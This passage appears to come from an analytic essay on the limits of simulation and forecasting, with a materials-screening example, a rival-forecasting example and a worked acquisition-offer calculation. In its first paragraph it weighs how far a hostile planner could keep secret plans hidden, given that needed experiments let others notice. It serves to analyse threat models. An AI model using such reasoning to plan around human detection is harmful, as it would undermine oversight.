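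Rough answers are already useful. A company can simulate 10,000 candidate materials, discard 90% of those remaining at each of three stages, and make only the last ten in a laboratory. The limit matters more for a plan that depends on an untested material working the first time. The planner would have to experiment, which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. This is a real obstacle to secret plans that rely on new technology, though a hostile planner might be able to do great harm with existing technology.

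#### Forecasting a rival's decisions

A forecaster can't simulate a rival's brain exactly, but missing information is the larger problem. A general may decide differently after a bad night's sleep or a private argument that the forecaster never hears about. Suppose a rival attacks 70% of the time in situations that look identical to the forecaster. No amount of computing can then make the forecaster right more than 70% of the time on average, so better sources would help more than a faster computer.

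An approximate forecast can be worth almost as much as a perfect one. Suppose a buyer values a company at $130 million and can make only one offer. The owner will accept any price above a secret minimum, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 million to $120 million. Without a forecast, the buyer does best to offer $105 million, for an average gain of about $15.6 million. With a forecast that is always within $5 million of the minimum, the buyer can offer $5 million more than the forecast and always succeed, for an average gain of $25 million. Knowing the minimum exactly would raise this only to about $30 million.

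The difficulty of computing equilibria does not prevent forecasts of this kind, as Cicero's success in Diplomacy shows.
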